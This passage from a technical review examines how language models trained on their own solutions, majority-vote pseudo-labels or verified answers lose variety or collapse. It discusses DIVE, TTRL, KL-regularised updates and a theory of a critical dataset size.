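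Meanwhile, Mistral-7B's solutions became more alike over the rounds. The share of distinct word sequences, the differences in meaning between solutions and the share of distinct equations all fell, among both correct and incorrect solutions.

They also trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on MATH's algebra problems, which were not in its training. Accuracy fell in the fine-tuning and alternating loops but rose with DPO alone. Wu and colleagues argued that DPO's gain came with worse performance on harder problems, because the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. But that gap can widen even when both levels improve. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the relative gap grows from 75% to 76%. Model size may also matter, since the alternating loop improved a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, although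 its solutions still became less varied.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result for true answers. It tracked variety through pass@k while Qwen-1.5-7B trained on its own solutions to GSM8K. When the model judged its own solutions, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, which means the model had stopped finding some rare correct answers. Pass@k did not fall when true labels replaced the model's judgments, but it fell again when a model ten times larger did the judging. Song and colleagues explain that an imperfect judge approves some wrong answers, which the model then produces more often, while true labels remove all wrong answers.

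The two papers measured different things, which may explain why they appear to disagree about true labels. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem are correct and use five different methods, and after training 45 are correct but all use the same method. The correct solutions are much less varied, but pass@50 is 100% both times. Wu and colleagues reported pass@k only for the first-round model, so their results don't show whether pass@k fell in later rounds.

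Qin and colleagues measured both kinds of variety in an ordinary DPO loop, using true answers and the same Mistral-7B model. Over six rounds, the solutions became less varied in wording and content, but the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts stayed stable. This share had little room to rise on GSM8K, where it was about 97%, but it was also stable on MATH, at around 60%. Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the difference in measures.

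Training on verified answers does not always protect pass@k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning with verified answers, pass@k at large k often falls while ordinary accuracy rises. Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But it stopped solving a larger number that it could previously solve. The later stages of training added little accuracy and caused most of the drop in pass@k.

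This can happen even if no wrong answer is ever rewarded. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.3 to 0.9 and, as a side effect, lowers it on another from 0.02 to 0.002. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 on the second problem falls from 99% to 40%. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a side effect of this kind, in which the loss of variety on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones. Adding a bonus for exploring less-tried final answers improved pass@k at every k tested.

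Random sampling also puts rare methods at a disadvantage. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 30% of attempts and by another in 3%. If training used every correct trace in exact proportion, the shares would become 91% and 9%, still a ratio of ten to one. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly proves that in reinforcement learning with complete information, each correct trace gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. But in a batch of ten attempts, the rarer method has only a 26% chance of appearing. When it is absent, only the common method gains. The same paper proves that a correct trace with a higher starting probability is at least as likely to gain as one with a lower starting probability.

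These losses do not always occur. When Shen and colleagues trained with true answers, pass@32 did not fall. The amount of training probably explains some of the difference between studies, since small losses have more time to build up in long reinforcement learning runs.

### Selecting for variety

DIVE tries to preserve variety by changing which correct and incorrect traces enter the DPO pairs. It keeps the traces from all earlier rounds in one pool and removes extreme outliers. It then picks a trace at random and repeatedly adds whichever remaining trace increases the variety of the selection most. Qin and colleagues compared this with an ordinary loop, again using Mistral-7B. With 50 new samples per question in each round, the best rounds gave these results:

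| Measure | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences in correct solutions | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Difference in meaning between correct solutions | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy with one attempt | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Solved at least once in 50 attempts | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

On GSM8K, both measures of variety rose by about 45% with no loss of accuracy. DIVE selects traces using these same two measures, so some improvement on them was likely. But the solutions were also more varied on nine other measures, including the number of distinct chains of equations.

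However, more varied solutions didn't consistently help the model solve more problems. On MATH, the share of problems solved within 50 attempts was two percentage points lower with DIVE when the researchers drew 50 samples per round, but three points higher when they drew 10. DIVE is useful where varied solutions are valuable in themselves, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to help a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

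Most of the gain in variety came from the selection step. On GSM8K, selection alone raised the share of distinct word sequences from 0.309 to 0.440, while keeping old traces without selection raised it only to 0.348. Without selection, the ordinary loop gave less varied results with 50 samples per round than with 10. Reusing old traces gave more varied results than drawing equally large pools afresh each round, and required 60 samples per question over six rounds instead of 210.

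Removing the outliers also matters. Qin and colleagues found that selecting for variety alone could lower accuracy, probably because it favoured poor solutions. An answer filter makes this more likely, since a trace that reaches the right answer by a strange route may be strange because its reasoning is wrong.

### When a majority vote beat the answer key

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where training with an answer key gave worse results than training with a majority vote. The researchers trained a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to judge which of two answers to a question is better. For each question with a short answer, the model wrote 16 answers. The researchers then paired a preferred answer with another in one of two ways: the most frequent answer with a random alternative (voting), or a correct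 answer with an incorrect one (the key).

The judge compared the answers in each pair and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept a trace only if the judge chose the preferred answer in both orders of presentation, then fine-tuned the judge on the kept traces and repeated the process. Average results with voting were 8.6% better on the reasoning questions of one benchmark and 9.5% better on the visual questions of another.

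Lin, Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that voting produced more training data, because the judge agreed more often with preferences based on voting than with those based on the answer key. To test this, they cut the voting set to the size of the answer-key set. Training on the smaller voting set gave worse results than before, but still better than training on the answer-key set, so the amount of data explains only part of the difference.

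Their second explanation is that a correct verdict can rest on unsound reasoning. In their one example, the judge focuses on style and misses a transcription error. This is plausible, since flawed reasoning often reaches correct answers elsewhere, but it can also happen with pairs chosen by vote. It would explain the difference only if unsound reasoning were more common in pairs chosen with the answer key, which the researchers didn't measure. They compared the quality of reasoning in 20 examples, but between early and late rounds of training, not between the two filters.

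Using the answer key could produce more unsound reasoning, because it can select a question that the model answered correctly only once in 16 attempts. A judge that can't tell why that answer is right and chooses at random would still pick it in both orders a quarter of the time. Voting excluded questions on which fewer than five answers agreed. This would remove many such cases when answers are numbers or short phrases, but very few multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random 16 times among four options gives at least one option five or more votes 98.5% of the time.

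A fairer test would apply the same agreement threshold to both filters, match the amounts of data and have people grade the judge's reasoning. Until someone runs that test, the result is weak evidence against using an answer key. The result also comes from one 11-billion-parameter model learning to compare answers, and a model learning to solve problems may respond differently.

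## Keeping traces that agree with the majority answer

Most loops without an answer key use the majority vote as their filter. In reinforcement learning, as in TTRL, each trace y earns the reward

r(y) = 1 if the answer of y is the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

Loops that use fine-tuning apply the same rule by keeping the traces that score 1. If two answers tie, the experiments in *Co-RL* (2026) take whichever the model sampled first, which amounts to a random choice.

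Voting helps when the model gives the correct answer more often than any other answer, which is how it raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K even before any training. The correct answer can win with less than half the votes, so the result depends heavily on whether the model's errors tend to produce the same wrong answer.

If a model is right in 40% of its samples and its errors spread evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10%, and a vote among 65 samples is right more than 99% of the time. If the errors are all the same answer, that answer gets 60%, and the vote is right only about 5% of the time. Errors on hard problems can be scattered. On AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues found that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the starting model's answers.

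With enough samples, the more probable of two answers almost always gets more votes, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves from the law of large numbers. The number of samples needed depends on the gap in probability between the two most probable answers. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses that gap to bound the chance that the most probable answer loses the vote when many answers are possible.

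### Two sources of voting error

For problems with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* splits the voting error exactly. Let ρ be the probability that a single sample is correct and m the number of samples, which is odd so that no vote can tie. The formula has two ingredients:

- B is 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong (ρ below 1/2) and 0 if it is right.
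- V is the sampling variation, the probability that the vote picks the model's less probable answer by chance.

The probability that the vote is wrong is then

U = (1 − B)·V + B·(1 − V).

When the model favours the right answer, the vote is wrong only if chance overturns that preference, so U = V. When the model favours the wrong answer, the vote is right only if chance overturns that preference, so U = 1 − V.

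More samples reduce V. The paper proves this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value:

V ≤ exp(−2m|ρ − 1/2|²).

The closer ρ is to 1/2, the more samples it takes to make V small. The table compares problems with ρ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.4, which have the same V because they are equally far from 1/2.

| Samples | V | Limit on V from the formula | Vote wrong if ρ = 0.6 | Vote wrong if ρ = 0.4 |
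|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 98% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 90% | 32% | 68% |
| 65 | 5% | 27% | 5% | 95% |

With ρ = 0.4, the majority vote is right only by chance, and drawing more samples makes that less likely. The bound from the formula is loose at these sample sizes, so it is more useful for showing that V shrinks than for choosing how many samples to draw.

In a training set that contains both kinds of problem, drawing more samples per problem helps only up to a point. If 70% of the problems have ρ = 0.6 and 30% have ρ = 0.4, the majority answer is wrong on 43% of problems with 5 samples and 32% with 65, but this share never falls below 30%. Adding more problems in the same proportions doesn't lower that floor. The paper's limit on the trained model's error includes the share of problems on which the most probable answer is wrong, which doesn't depend on the size of the training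 set.

Experiments with different numbers of samples fit this account. The paper reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct was trained on AMC with 16, 32 and 64 samples per problem, larger votes gave steadier pseudo-labels and steadier improvement. In a longer run on a larger set, He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed earlier with 32 samples per problem than with 16, and lasted the whole run with 8. They think larger groups strengthened the majority's signal and so sped up the narrowing. But their larger groups also gave the model more traces to train on, so the vote may not be the only cause.

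### Agreement can rise while the answers stay wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also reports a run in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The accuracy of the majority answers, which served as pseudo-labels, stayed close to zero from the start, while the average share of samples agreeing with them rose to nearly one. The model's accuracy, averaged over 32 samples per problem, ended at zero.

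The drop was tiny because the starting model solved only 0.8% of its attempts, but the run shows that a model's answers can agree more without becoming more accurate.

The same model lost far more accuracy on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. TTRL lowered its score from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what guessing would give. On the same questions, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a model of the same size with more mathematical training, from 55.2% to 65.9%. These final scores don't show whether wrong majorities or something else, such as a breakdown in the format of the answers, caused the drop.

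The paper proposes a training method that updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close. The method matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. But it addresses only sampling variation and cannot correct a confident wrong majority. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapsed with this method too.

### How repeated votes sharpen a preference

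In a loop, each vote changes the model that supplies the samples for the next vote. He and colleagues work out where this leads. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning, in which training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from a reference model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets how strongly training penalises that distance.

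The best solution has a simple form. Write q(y) for the probability of trace y under the reference model and p(y) for its probability after training. Giving a little more probability to y adds r(y) to the reward term and costs β·ln(p(y)/q(y)) in the distance term, plus a constant that is the same for every trace. At the optimum, the difference r(y) − β·ln(p(y)/q(y)) must be equal for all traces, since otherwise moving probability from one trace to another would still improve the total. Solving for p(y) gives

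p(y) = q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With a majority-vote reward, r(y) is either 1 or 0. The update therefore multiplies the probability of every trace that reaches the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales everything. If the majority answer had total probability p before the update, it now has

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

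The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all other answers combined. Each full update multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose one wrong answer has 45% of the probability, the right answer has 35%, and ten other wrong answers have 2% each. If β is 1 and each newly trained model becomes the reference for the next update, the odds of the leading wrong answer start at 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and grow by a factor of about 2.72 with each update.

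| Full updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

Before training, 32 samples would almost certainly have included the right answer. After four updates, the chance that they include it is about 36%. Another method of choosing among the samples, such as a calculation that checks each answer, would therefore have a right answer to choose much less often. If the right answer had started at 45% of samples, the same arithmetic would have raised it to 98%.

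The table also shows how a loop can lose the protection that scattered errors give it. Traces with some other wrong answer, which correctly earn 0, fall from 20% of the samples at the start to under 1% after four updates. In Zuo and colleagues' AIME 2024 run, reward accuracy fell from an initial 92% but stayed above 75%.

### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

He and colleagues prove that if this process continues, the probability of the first majority answer approaches 1. The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. Without the second assumption, the updates could keep shrinking and the probability could level off below 1.

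The convergence is geometric. Near the end, each update multiplies the probability left on other answers by a roughly constant factor. With full updates, that factor is e^(−1/β), so for β = 1 each update removes about 63% of the remaining probability. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance to the full update, it removes about 6%.

The resulting model produces only traces that reach the majority answer, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. The theorem therefore predicts that the model loses variety in its answers but not in its ways of reaching the majority answer. When a real loop also loses the rarer method, the cause is something the theorem leaves out, such as small samples that happen to contain no examples of that method.

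*Co-RL* reaches a similar conclusion for two answers without assuming that the same answer wins every vote. It calculates the average effect of an update that, like GRPO's, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The more probable answer tends to gain probability, so the two are in balance only when each has a probability of exactly one half. In that calculation, a vote of 7 to 5 has almost twice the effect on the model of a vote of 11 to 1.

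The result also depends on which model serves as the reference. In the table, each update uses the latest model as its reference. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that if the reference is always the starting model and the reward stays the same, repeating full optimisation can keep returning the distribution reached at the first update. In the example, the wrong answer would rise to 69% and stay there. A fixed reference limits how far the preference can grow, but the right answer would still fall from 35% to 20%.

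A softer reward, such as one based on each answer's share of the samples, slows the process without reversing it. For a reward equal to that share, He and colleagues derive the full update. Applying it four times to the example above raises the leading wrong answer from 45% to 71% and lowers the right answer from 35% to 25%, so the right answer is still easy to find by sampling. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* starts from a share-based reward and adds a bonus for rare answers that the model reaches with confidence, which can favour a minority answer. With the complete method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 19.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for ordinary TTRL.

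### Real updates are smaller and noisier

A real training step moves only part of the way to the full update. He et al. tested this by training a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 traces per step. The majority answers had 7% to 15% of the probability at step 1, 18% to 40% by step 10, and more than 98% by step 50. Their probability rose at each of the first ten steps, and the majority answer never changed.

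On one of these problems, the majority answer's share began at 12.7%. A full update with β = 1 would have raised it to 28% at once, but the real run took about eight steps to reach that level. The comparison is only illustrative, because the experiments did not use β = 1 and their default runs had no distance penalty.

Adding a penalty with β = 0.005 in a run on many problems delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. He and colleagues attribute this to the reward and the penalty pulling the model in opposite directions. The formula suggests a simpler reason, that the penalty was too weak to restrain the model much. At β = 0.005, a full update multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^200, which would take an answer from 45% to near certainty. The change was probably gradual because each training step was small.

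The assumption of a stable majority is harder to meet in practice. With 1,024 samples, the 35% answer in the earlier example would beat the 45% answer less than once in a thousand votes. With 8 samples, a more typical number, it would win about 38% of the time if ties were broken at random. Each such win makes the model more likely to produce the right answer, which improves that answer's chances in the next vote.

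*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this feedback as a race between the leading answers, with a random outcome even when the training steps are small. Two runs from the same starting model could therefore settle on different answers to the same problem. The answer that starts ahead is more likely to win, especially if its lead is large, but on a closely divided problem the result of one run is a poor predictor of the next.

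### Training on one problem at a time

If training mainly strengthens existing preferences, it should rarely change whether a model's top answer is correct. He and colleagues' separate runs on 25 MATH-500 problems fit this prediction. They took the top answer to be the one the model reached by always choosing its most likely next token, and its correctness changed in only 3 cases. However, those runs used an entropy reward, not voting. Each trace's reward was the average log-probability of its tokens, so more probable text received a higher reward, whatever answer the other traces gave.

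In the two problems that went from wrong to right, the trace with the highest reward was usually correct even while the top answer was wrong. In the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward trace kept switching between correct and incorrect. When the highest-reward trace did not give the top answer, training tended to follow the reward.

Voting can also change a model's top answer, but the mechanism is different. The model's most likely next words may lead to one answer while a larger number of less likely traces lead to another. The second answer then wins the vote, and training can make it the top answer. The rate of 3 in 25 therefore doesn't estimate how often voting would correct or spoil an answer. It is also imprecise for the entropy reward, because with so few problems the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

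### A small model that lost accuracy

*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (Kulkarni, 2025) reports a complete loop of writing, voting and fine-tuning that made a model worse. The task was to fill in product details for an online shop, such as a suitcase's pattern or lock type, from photographs. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, has 3 billion parameters and reads both images and text.

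Kulkarni first fine-tuned the model on 627 labels with short explanations, all written by a larger model, GPT-4o-mini. This raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 75.1% on a test set with manually checked answers. The loop then used 5,000 unlabeled product listings. For each detail, the model wrote seven traces, and if more than half agreed on an answer, that answer became the pseudo-label. Kulkarni fine-tuned the model on the agreeing traces, had the updated model write new ones, and repeated the process. Accuracy fell to 66.5%, below the original 71.7%.

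Kulkarni also trained the model with DPO, using the same voting rule and pairing each trace that disagreed with the majority with one that agreed. Accuracy rose to 85.7%. The two methods also responded differently to the number of unlabelled listings:

| Unlabelled listings | Fine-tuning on majority traces | DPO on majority and other traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| 2,000 | 75.5% | 83.6% |
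| 3,000 | 73.0% | 84.0% |
| 4,000 | 73.1% | 85.2% |
| 5,000 | 66.5% | 85.7% |

With 1,000 listings, even plain fine-tuning improved on the model's initial 75.1%, so voting was not harmful in itself. The decline came as the set grew. Kulkarni suggests that a small model writes very similar traces and training on them concentrates its probability on a few outputs. The majority then increasingly reflects the model's biases, and each repetition amplifies its early mistakes.

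This explanation is a conjecture, since Kulkarni reports neither the accuracy of the pseudo-labels nor the variety of the traces from one repetition to the next. Wrong majorities alone can't explain the result, because DPO started from the same model and the same kind of votes and improved steadily. One difference is that DPO skips every case in which all seven traces agree, whereas plain fine-tuning trains on those cases too. The model has least to learn from them, and when the shared answer is wrong, no trace contradicts it. A larger set may also have meant more training steps, which could themselves have done damage.

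A stricter agreement threshold does not necessarily help. In the DPO experiments, accuracy was 85.7% when more than half the traces had to agree, but 82.5% when more than 80% had to. Kulkarni attributes the lower accuracy to less data passing the filter.

The improved answers didn't always come with better reasoning. In one of Kulkarni's examples, the model wrongly described the pattern on a shoe's heel as a floral print before DPO. After DPO it correctly answered "Solid", but explained that the heel had colourful designs that were "simple and playful".

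### Problems affect one another

The convergence theorem treats each problem separately and assumes that only the votes on a problem can change the model's answers to it. But a language model uses the same weights for every problem. If it learns to handle fractions from problems where its majority answer is right, it may then correctly answer a problem where its majority answer was wrong.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) provides good evidence that a model trained on majority votes can correct a wrong majority on one problem through its training on others. It compared training on majority votes with training on true answers, and found that 7.5% of the majority-vote rewards differed from those the true answers would have given. The errors these rewards introduced on different problems pushed the weights in almost unrelated directions, so they largely cancel when training averages over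 a batch. For example, if a hundred errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, their average is only about a tenth as large as each one.

Some errors did not cancel. In the voting run, the gap between the average majority-vote reward and the model's accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the run with true answers it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. So the model in the voting run was becoming more consistent on some wrong answers, even as training on other problems helped it.

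*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* compares models' answers after training on MATH-500 with their first majority votes. After training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of the problems that its first vote had got right, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct solved nearly all of its own. Both also solved some problems that their first vote had got wrong. The paper suggests that reasoning shared between related problems may explain these gains, and that repeated training on wrong majorities explains some of the losses. Neither the gains nor the losses would have occurred if the models had simply settled on their first majority answer to every problem.

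Harm can spread between problems in the same way. In one extreme test, He and colleagues had a model write eight traces for each of 1,024 problems, took a majority vote on each problem once, and updated the model 1,024 times without voting again. The average majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, as the theorem's formula predicts, because the model had learned to give the answers that won the original votes. But accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero, which the formula does not predict.

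## Choosing how many problems to train on

The run in which fixed votes drove accuracy to zero used 1,024 problems, but majority-vote training is much more stable with a few dozen. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so only the number of different problems changed. They used three random seeds for each of the three smallest subset sizes.

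| Problems in the set | Average visits to each problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | stable |
| 128 | 150 | stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | collapsed |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | collapsed |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | collapsed |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | collapsed |

In the collapsed runs, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. All three runs on 512 problems collapsed, and none of those on 32 did. For this model and this length of training, the boundary lies between 128 and 512 problems, but the researchers tried no sizes in between that would locate it more precisely.

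The visits column shows that repetition alone doesn't cause the collapse. The model stayed stable when it practised each of 32 problems 600 times, but collapsed when it saw each of 16,384 problems about once.

He et al. suggest that a small set leads to "localized overfitting", in which the model learns the answers to a few problems through small changes that leave its general behaviour alone, while a large set forces changes throughout. To test this, they measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model on the training problems. After 600 steps, it was 0.057 for 32 problems and about twice that for 512.

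The measurement fits their explanation, but the drift may also be small because training had almost stopped well before step 600. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem once all its traces agree, and it soon reached near-complete agreement on the 32 problems.

The researchers also compared training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with training on all of DAPO-17k. In the AMC run, accuracy rose on AMC and on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set, and then levelled off. In the DAPO run, accuracy rose at first and then declined.

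In another comparison, the researchers trained the model for one pass through each of four datasets, which ranged from about 8,000 to 56,000 problems. The two largest sets showed the clearest signs of collapse. However, one pass through a larger set takes more training steps, so this comparison can't separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of longer training.

### Gains from wrong majorities

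He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which voting should have been harmful. They sampled 64 answers to each candidate problem from the starting model and kept problems where the most frequent answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. Training used votes among only 8 samples, so in a few early steps one or two of the pseudo-labels were right. After step 100, all of them were wrong and the model was settling on its wrong answers, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

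The researchers again point to localized overfitting, in which the model learns 32 wrong answers as isolated facts and keeps its general ability. That could explain why the model didn't collapse, but not why it improved.

Wrong pseudo-labels can't have taught the model the right answers, so the improvement must have another source. The model may have learned to state its answers in a readable form, as a Qwen model did early in training in Shen and colleagues' study. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* also notes that even random rewards can help some base models. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would show how much of the gain depended on voting.

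Small sets don't always give good results. The AIME 2025 run in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* used only 30 problems and ended with an accuracy of zero. But that run tested the model on the same problems it had learned wrong answers to, while He and colleagues tested theirs on other problems. Training on a small set of wrong majority answers may therefore do little harm on other problems and still ruin the model's answers to the training problems.

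Those answers are also hard to correct by more training of the same kind. *The Race Is Decided Early!* trained three language models on multiple-choice questions, up to 64 per run, and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the runs continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions were decided, and no other answer later overtook the winner.

### Why more problems can make training less stable

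*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* offers a mathematical explanation of the size effect. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so some changes to the weights favour the same answer on all of them. For example, a change might make the number 1 more likely wherever the model has to state an answer. Every problem in the training set can reinforce such a change, while a change that affects only one problem is reinforced only when that problem comes up.

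The theory starts with a single problem that has two possible answers, + and −. The model's preference is the logit z, the natural logarithm of the odds of +. A logit of 0 means a 50% probability of +, 0.5 means 62% and 2 means 88%. With a vote among three samples, the average update to z is proportional to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of +. F is positive when the model favours + and negative when it favours −, so training strengthens whichever answer leads. The push is weak when the model is undecided, because the vote goes either way, and weak again when the model is almost certain. It is strongest at a logit of about 1.32, or a probability of 79%.

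Now suppose there are N problems, and the logit of problem i is u_i + λv. The number u_i affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and the coupling λ measures how strongly v moves each problem's logit. With a learning rate of η, the average rate of change of each logit is

(η/N) · F(z_i) + ηλ² · (average of F over all problems).

The first term is the sharpening of that problem alone. It shrinks as N grows because each problem comes up less often. The second term comes from the shared direction and doesn't shrink, because every problem in every batch contributes to it.

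If half the problems lean towards + and the other half lean equally strongly towards −, their contributions to the shared term cancel. Sampling noise soon disturbs this balance. The table shows what happens when a random fluctuation adds 0.1 to every logit.

| Starting logits | After the fluctuation | Push towards + | Push towards − | Effect on the fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.5 | +0.6 and −0.4 | 0.067 | 0.047 | grows |
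| +2 and −2 | +2.1 and −1.9 | 0.076 | 0.084 | shrinks |

Problems amplify a shared bias when the model is undecided on them and damp it when the model is confident. The switch occurs at the peak of F, where the logit is about 1.32.

The result of training therefore depends on whether the problems pass the peak before the shared bias grows too large. The model grows more confident in its answer to each problem as it trains, and once the problems pass the peak, a small shared bias shrinks. With more problems, passing the peak takes longer, but the shared bias grows just as fast. If it becomes large enough in the meantime, it flips the model's answers to problems where it leaned the other way, and every problem ends up with the same answer.

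This fits the experiment with different dataset sizes. With 32 problems, the model's answer to each one could settle early in the run. With 16,384, its answers to many problems had probably still not settled by the end, so the shared bias had time to grow.

### The critical number of problems

To find out who wins the race, the theory compares two rates. The shared bias grows at the rate ηλ²F′(z), where F′ is the slope of F, and each problem's confidence rises at the rate ηF(z)/N. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the growth of the bias for each unit of added confidence. Adding this up from the starting confidence to the peak of F gives a total growth by a factor of e^Λ, with

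Λ = λ²N · ln(F\*/F(a)).

Collapse occurs when this growth makes the initial bias δ large enough to flip answers, roughly when δ · e^Λ reaches 1. Solving for N gives the critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F\*/F(a))).

The symbols are:

- N_c, the number of training problems above which the theory predicts collapse;
- δ, the size of the initial shared bias, which comes from sampling noise;
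- λ, the strength of the coupling between the problems;
- a, the initial confidence, meaning how far each problem's logit starts from zero;
- F(a), the strength of a problem's push at that confidence;
- F\*, the largest value F can reach, about 0.096.

For an initial confidence of a = 0.5, F(a) is about 0.058 and ln(F\*/F(a)) is 0.514. In the paper's simulations, collapse set in when Λ passed about 2.6, which corresponds to a 13-fold growth of the bias. This measured threshold can replace ln(1/δ). With λ = 0.1, the critical number is

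N_c ≈ 2.6 / (0.1² × 0.514) ≈ 506.

A direct fit to simulations with these settings gave 536 as the size at which half the runs collapse.

The critical number of 506 can't be reliably connected with the boundary that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512, because λ is not known for a real language model. The value 0.1 was chosen for the simulations. Doubling it would lower the critical number to about 126, and halving it would raise it to about 2,000.

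The critical number also depends heavily on the model's initial confidence. In the simulations, raising a from 0.15 to 1.1, which raises the preferred answer's probability from 54% to 75%, increased the critical number from 189 to 8,740. When every problem started beyond the peak of F, the model's preferred answer didn't change on any of them, even with 16,384 problems and much longer training. Increasing the batch size 16-fold only about doubled the critical number, while switching to Adam, a widely used training algorithm, raised it about ninefold.

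In the theory, practising one problem can also make the model more confident in its existing answers to others. All the problems then pass the peak sooner, which protects against collapse. If this effect is strong enough, collapse doesn't happen, however many problems the model trains on.

The formula is a poor guide to other settings, though. In simulations with GRPO, increasing the samples per vote from 3 to 16 raised the critical number from 548 to 1,557. But in He and colleagues' runs on a language model, using more samples made collapse happen sooner. Both results can be true, because the critical number determines whether a run has too many problems to be stable, not how quickly an unstable run fails. Drawing more samples because of the formula might therefore hasten collapse instead of preventing it.

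### Tests on a small network

The same paper tests the theory on a small Transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The network reads six digits and decides whether the first three add up to more than the last three. Different versions reached between 82% and 92% accuracy after brief training with true answers, and then went through majority-vote training.

An ordinary version of the network can drift towards + on every input at once. Another version cancels this drift by processing the digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracting one result from the other. This version didn't collapse in any of 168 runs, but when a strong shared bias was added back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction caused the collapse, at least in this network.

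As expected, training on more problems also made collapse more likely. In one setting, the ordinary network collapsed in none of 6 runs with 16 problems and in all 6 with 512 or more. In a typical collapse, accuracy on new problems fell from 82% to 50%, the same as guessing.

The theory was much less successful at predicting which settings would lead to collapse. Its best forecast, based on measurements of the network before majority-vote training, was right in 71% of cases, while predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%. Almost all the forecast's errors were missed collapses. For one confident network, the predicted growth of the shared bias was zero to three decimal places, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

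One reason is that the couplings change during training. In one network, the measure of the protective effect fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within one pass through the problems. But the couplings changed much less in the ordinary networks, so this doesn't explain their unexpected collapses. The paper suggests chance imbalances in small training sets and other shared directions as possible causes, but doesn't separate their effects.

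The theory also suggests a remedy, a bonus that rewards the model for keeping its answers evenly split between + and − across a batch. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the pooled answers, which is highest when the split is even. It has no effect while the answers are balanced and counteracts the drift when they all move the same way. In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs collapsed to one answer without the bonus, and none of 24 runs collapsed with the bonus at or above the predicted weight of 0.5.

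Accuracy still fell to chance. The bonus only prevents the network from favouring one answer overall. Other shared directions move many problems together, some towards + and some towards −, so the totals stay even. When the bonus blocked the strongest direction, training followed one of these instead. The network became confident and gave both answers about equally often, but it chose between them by an arbitrary rule that had little to do with the task. A varied mix of answers across problems therefore doesn't show that a model is still solving them.

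### A language model that answered "1"

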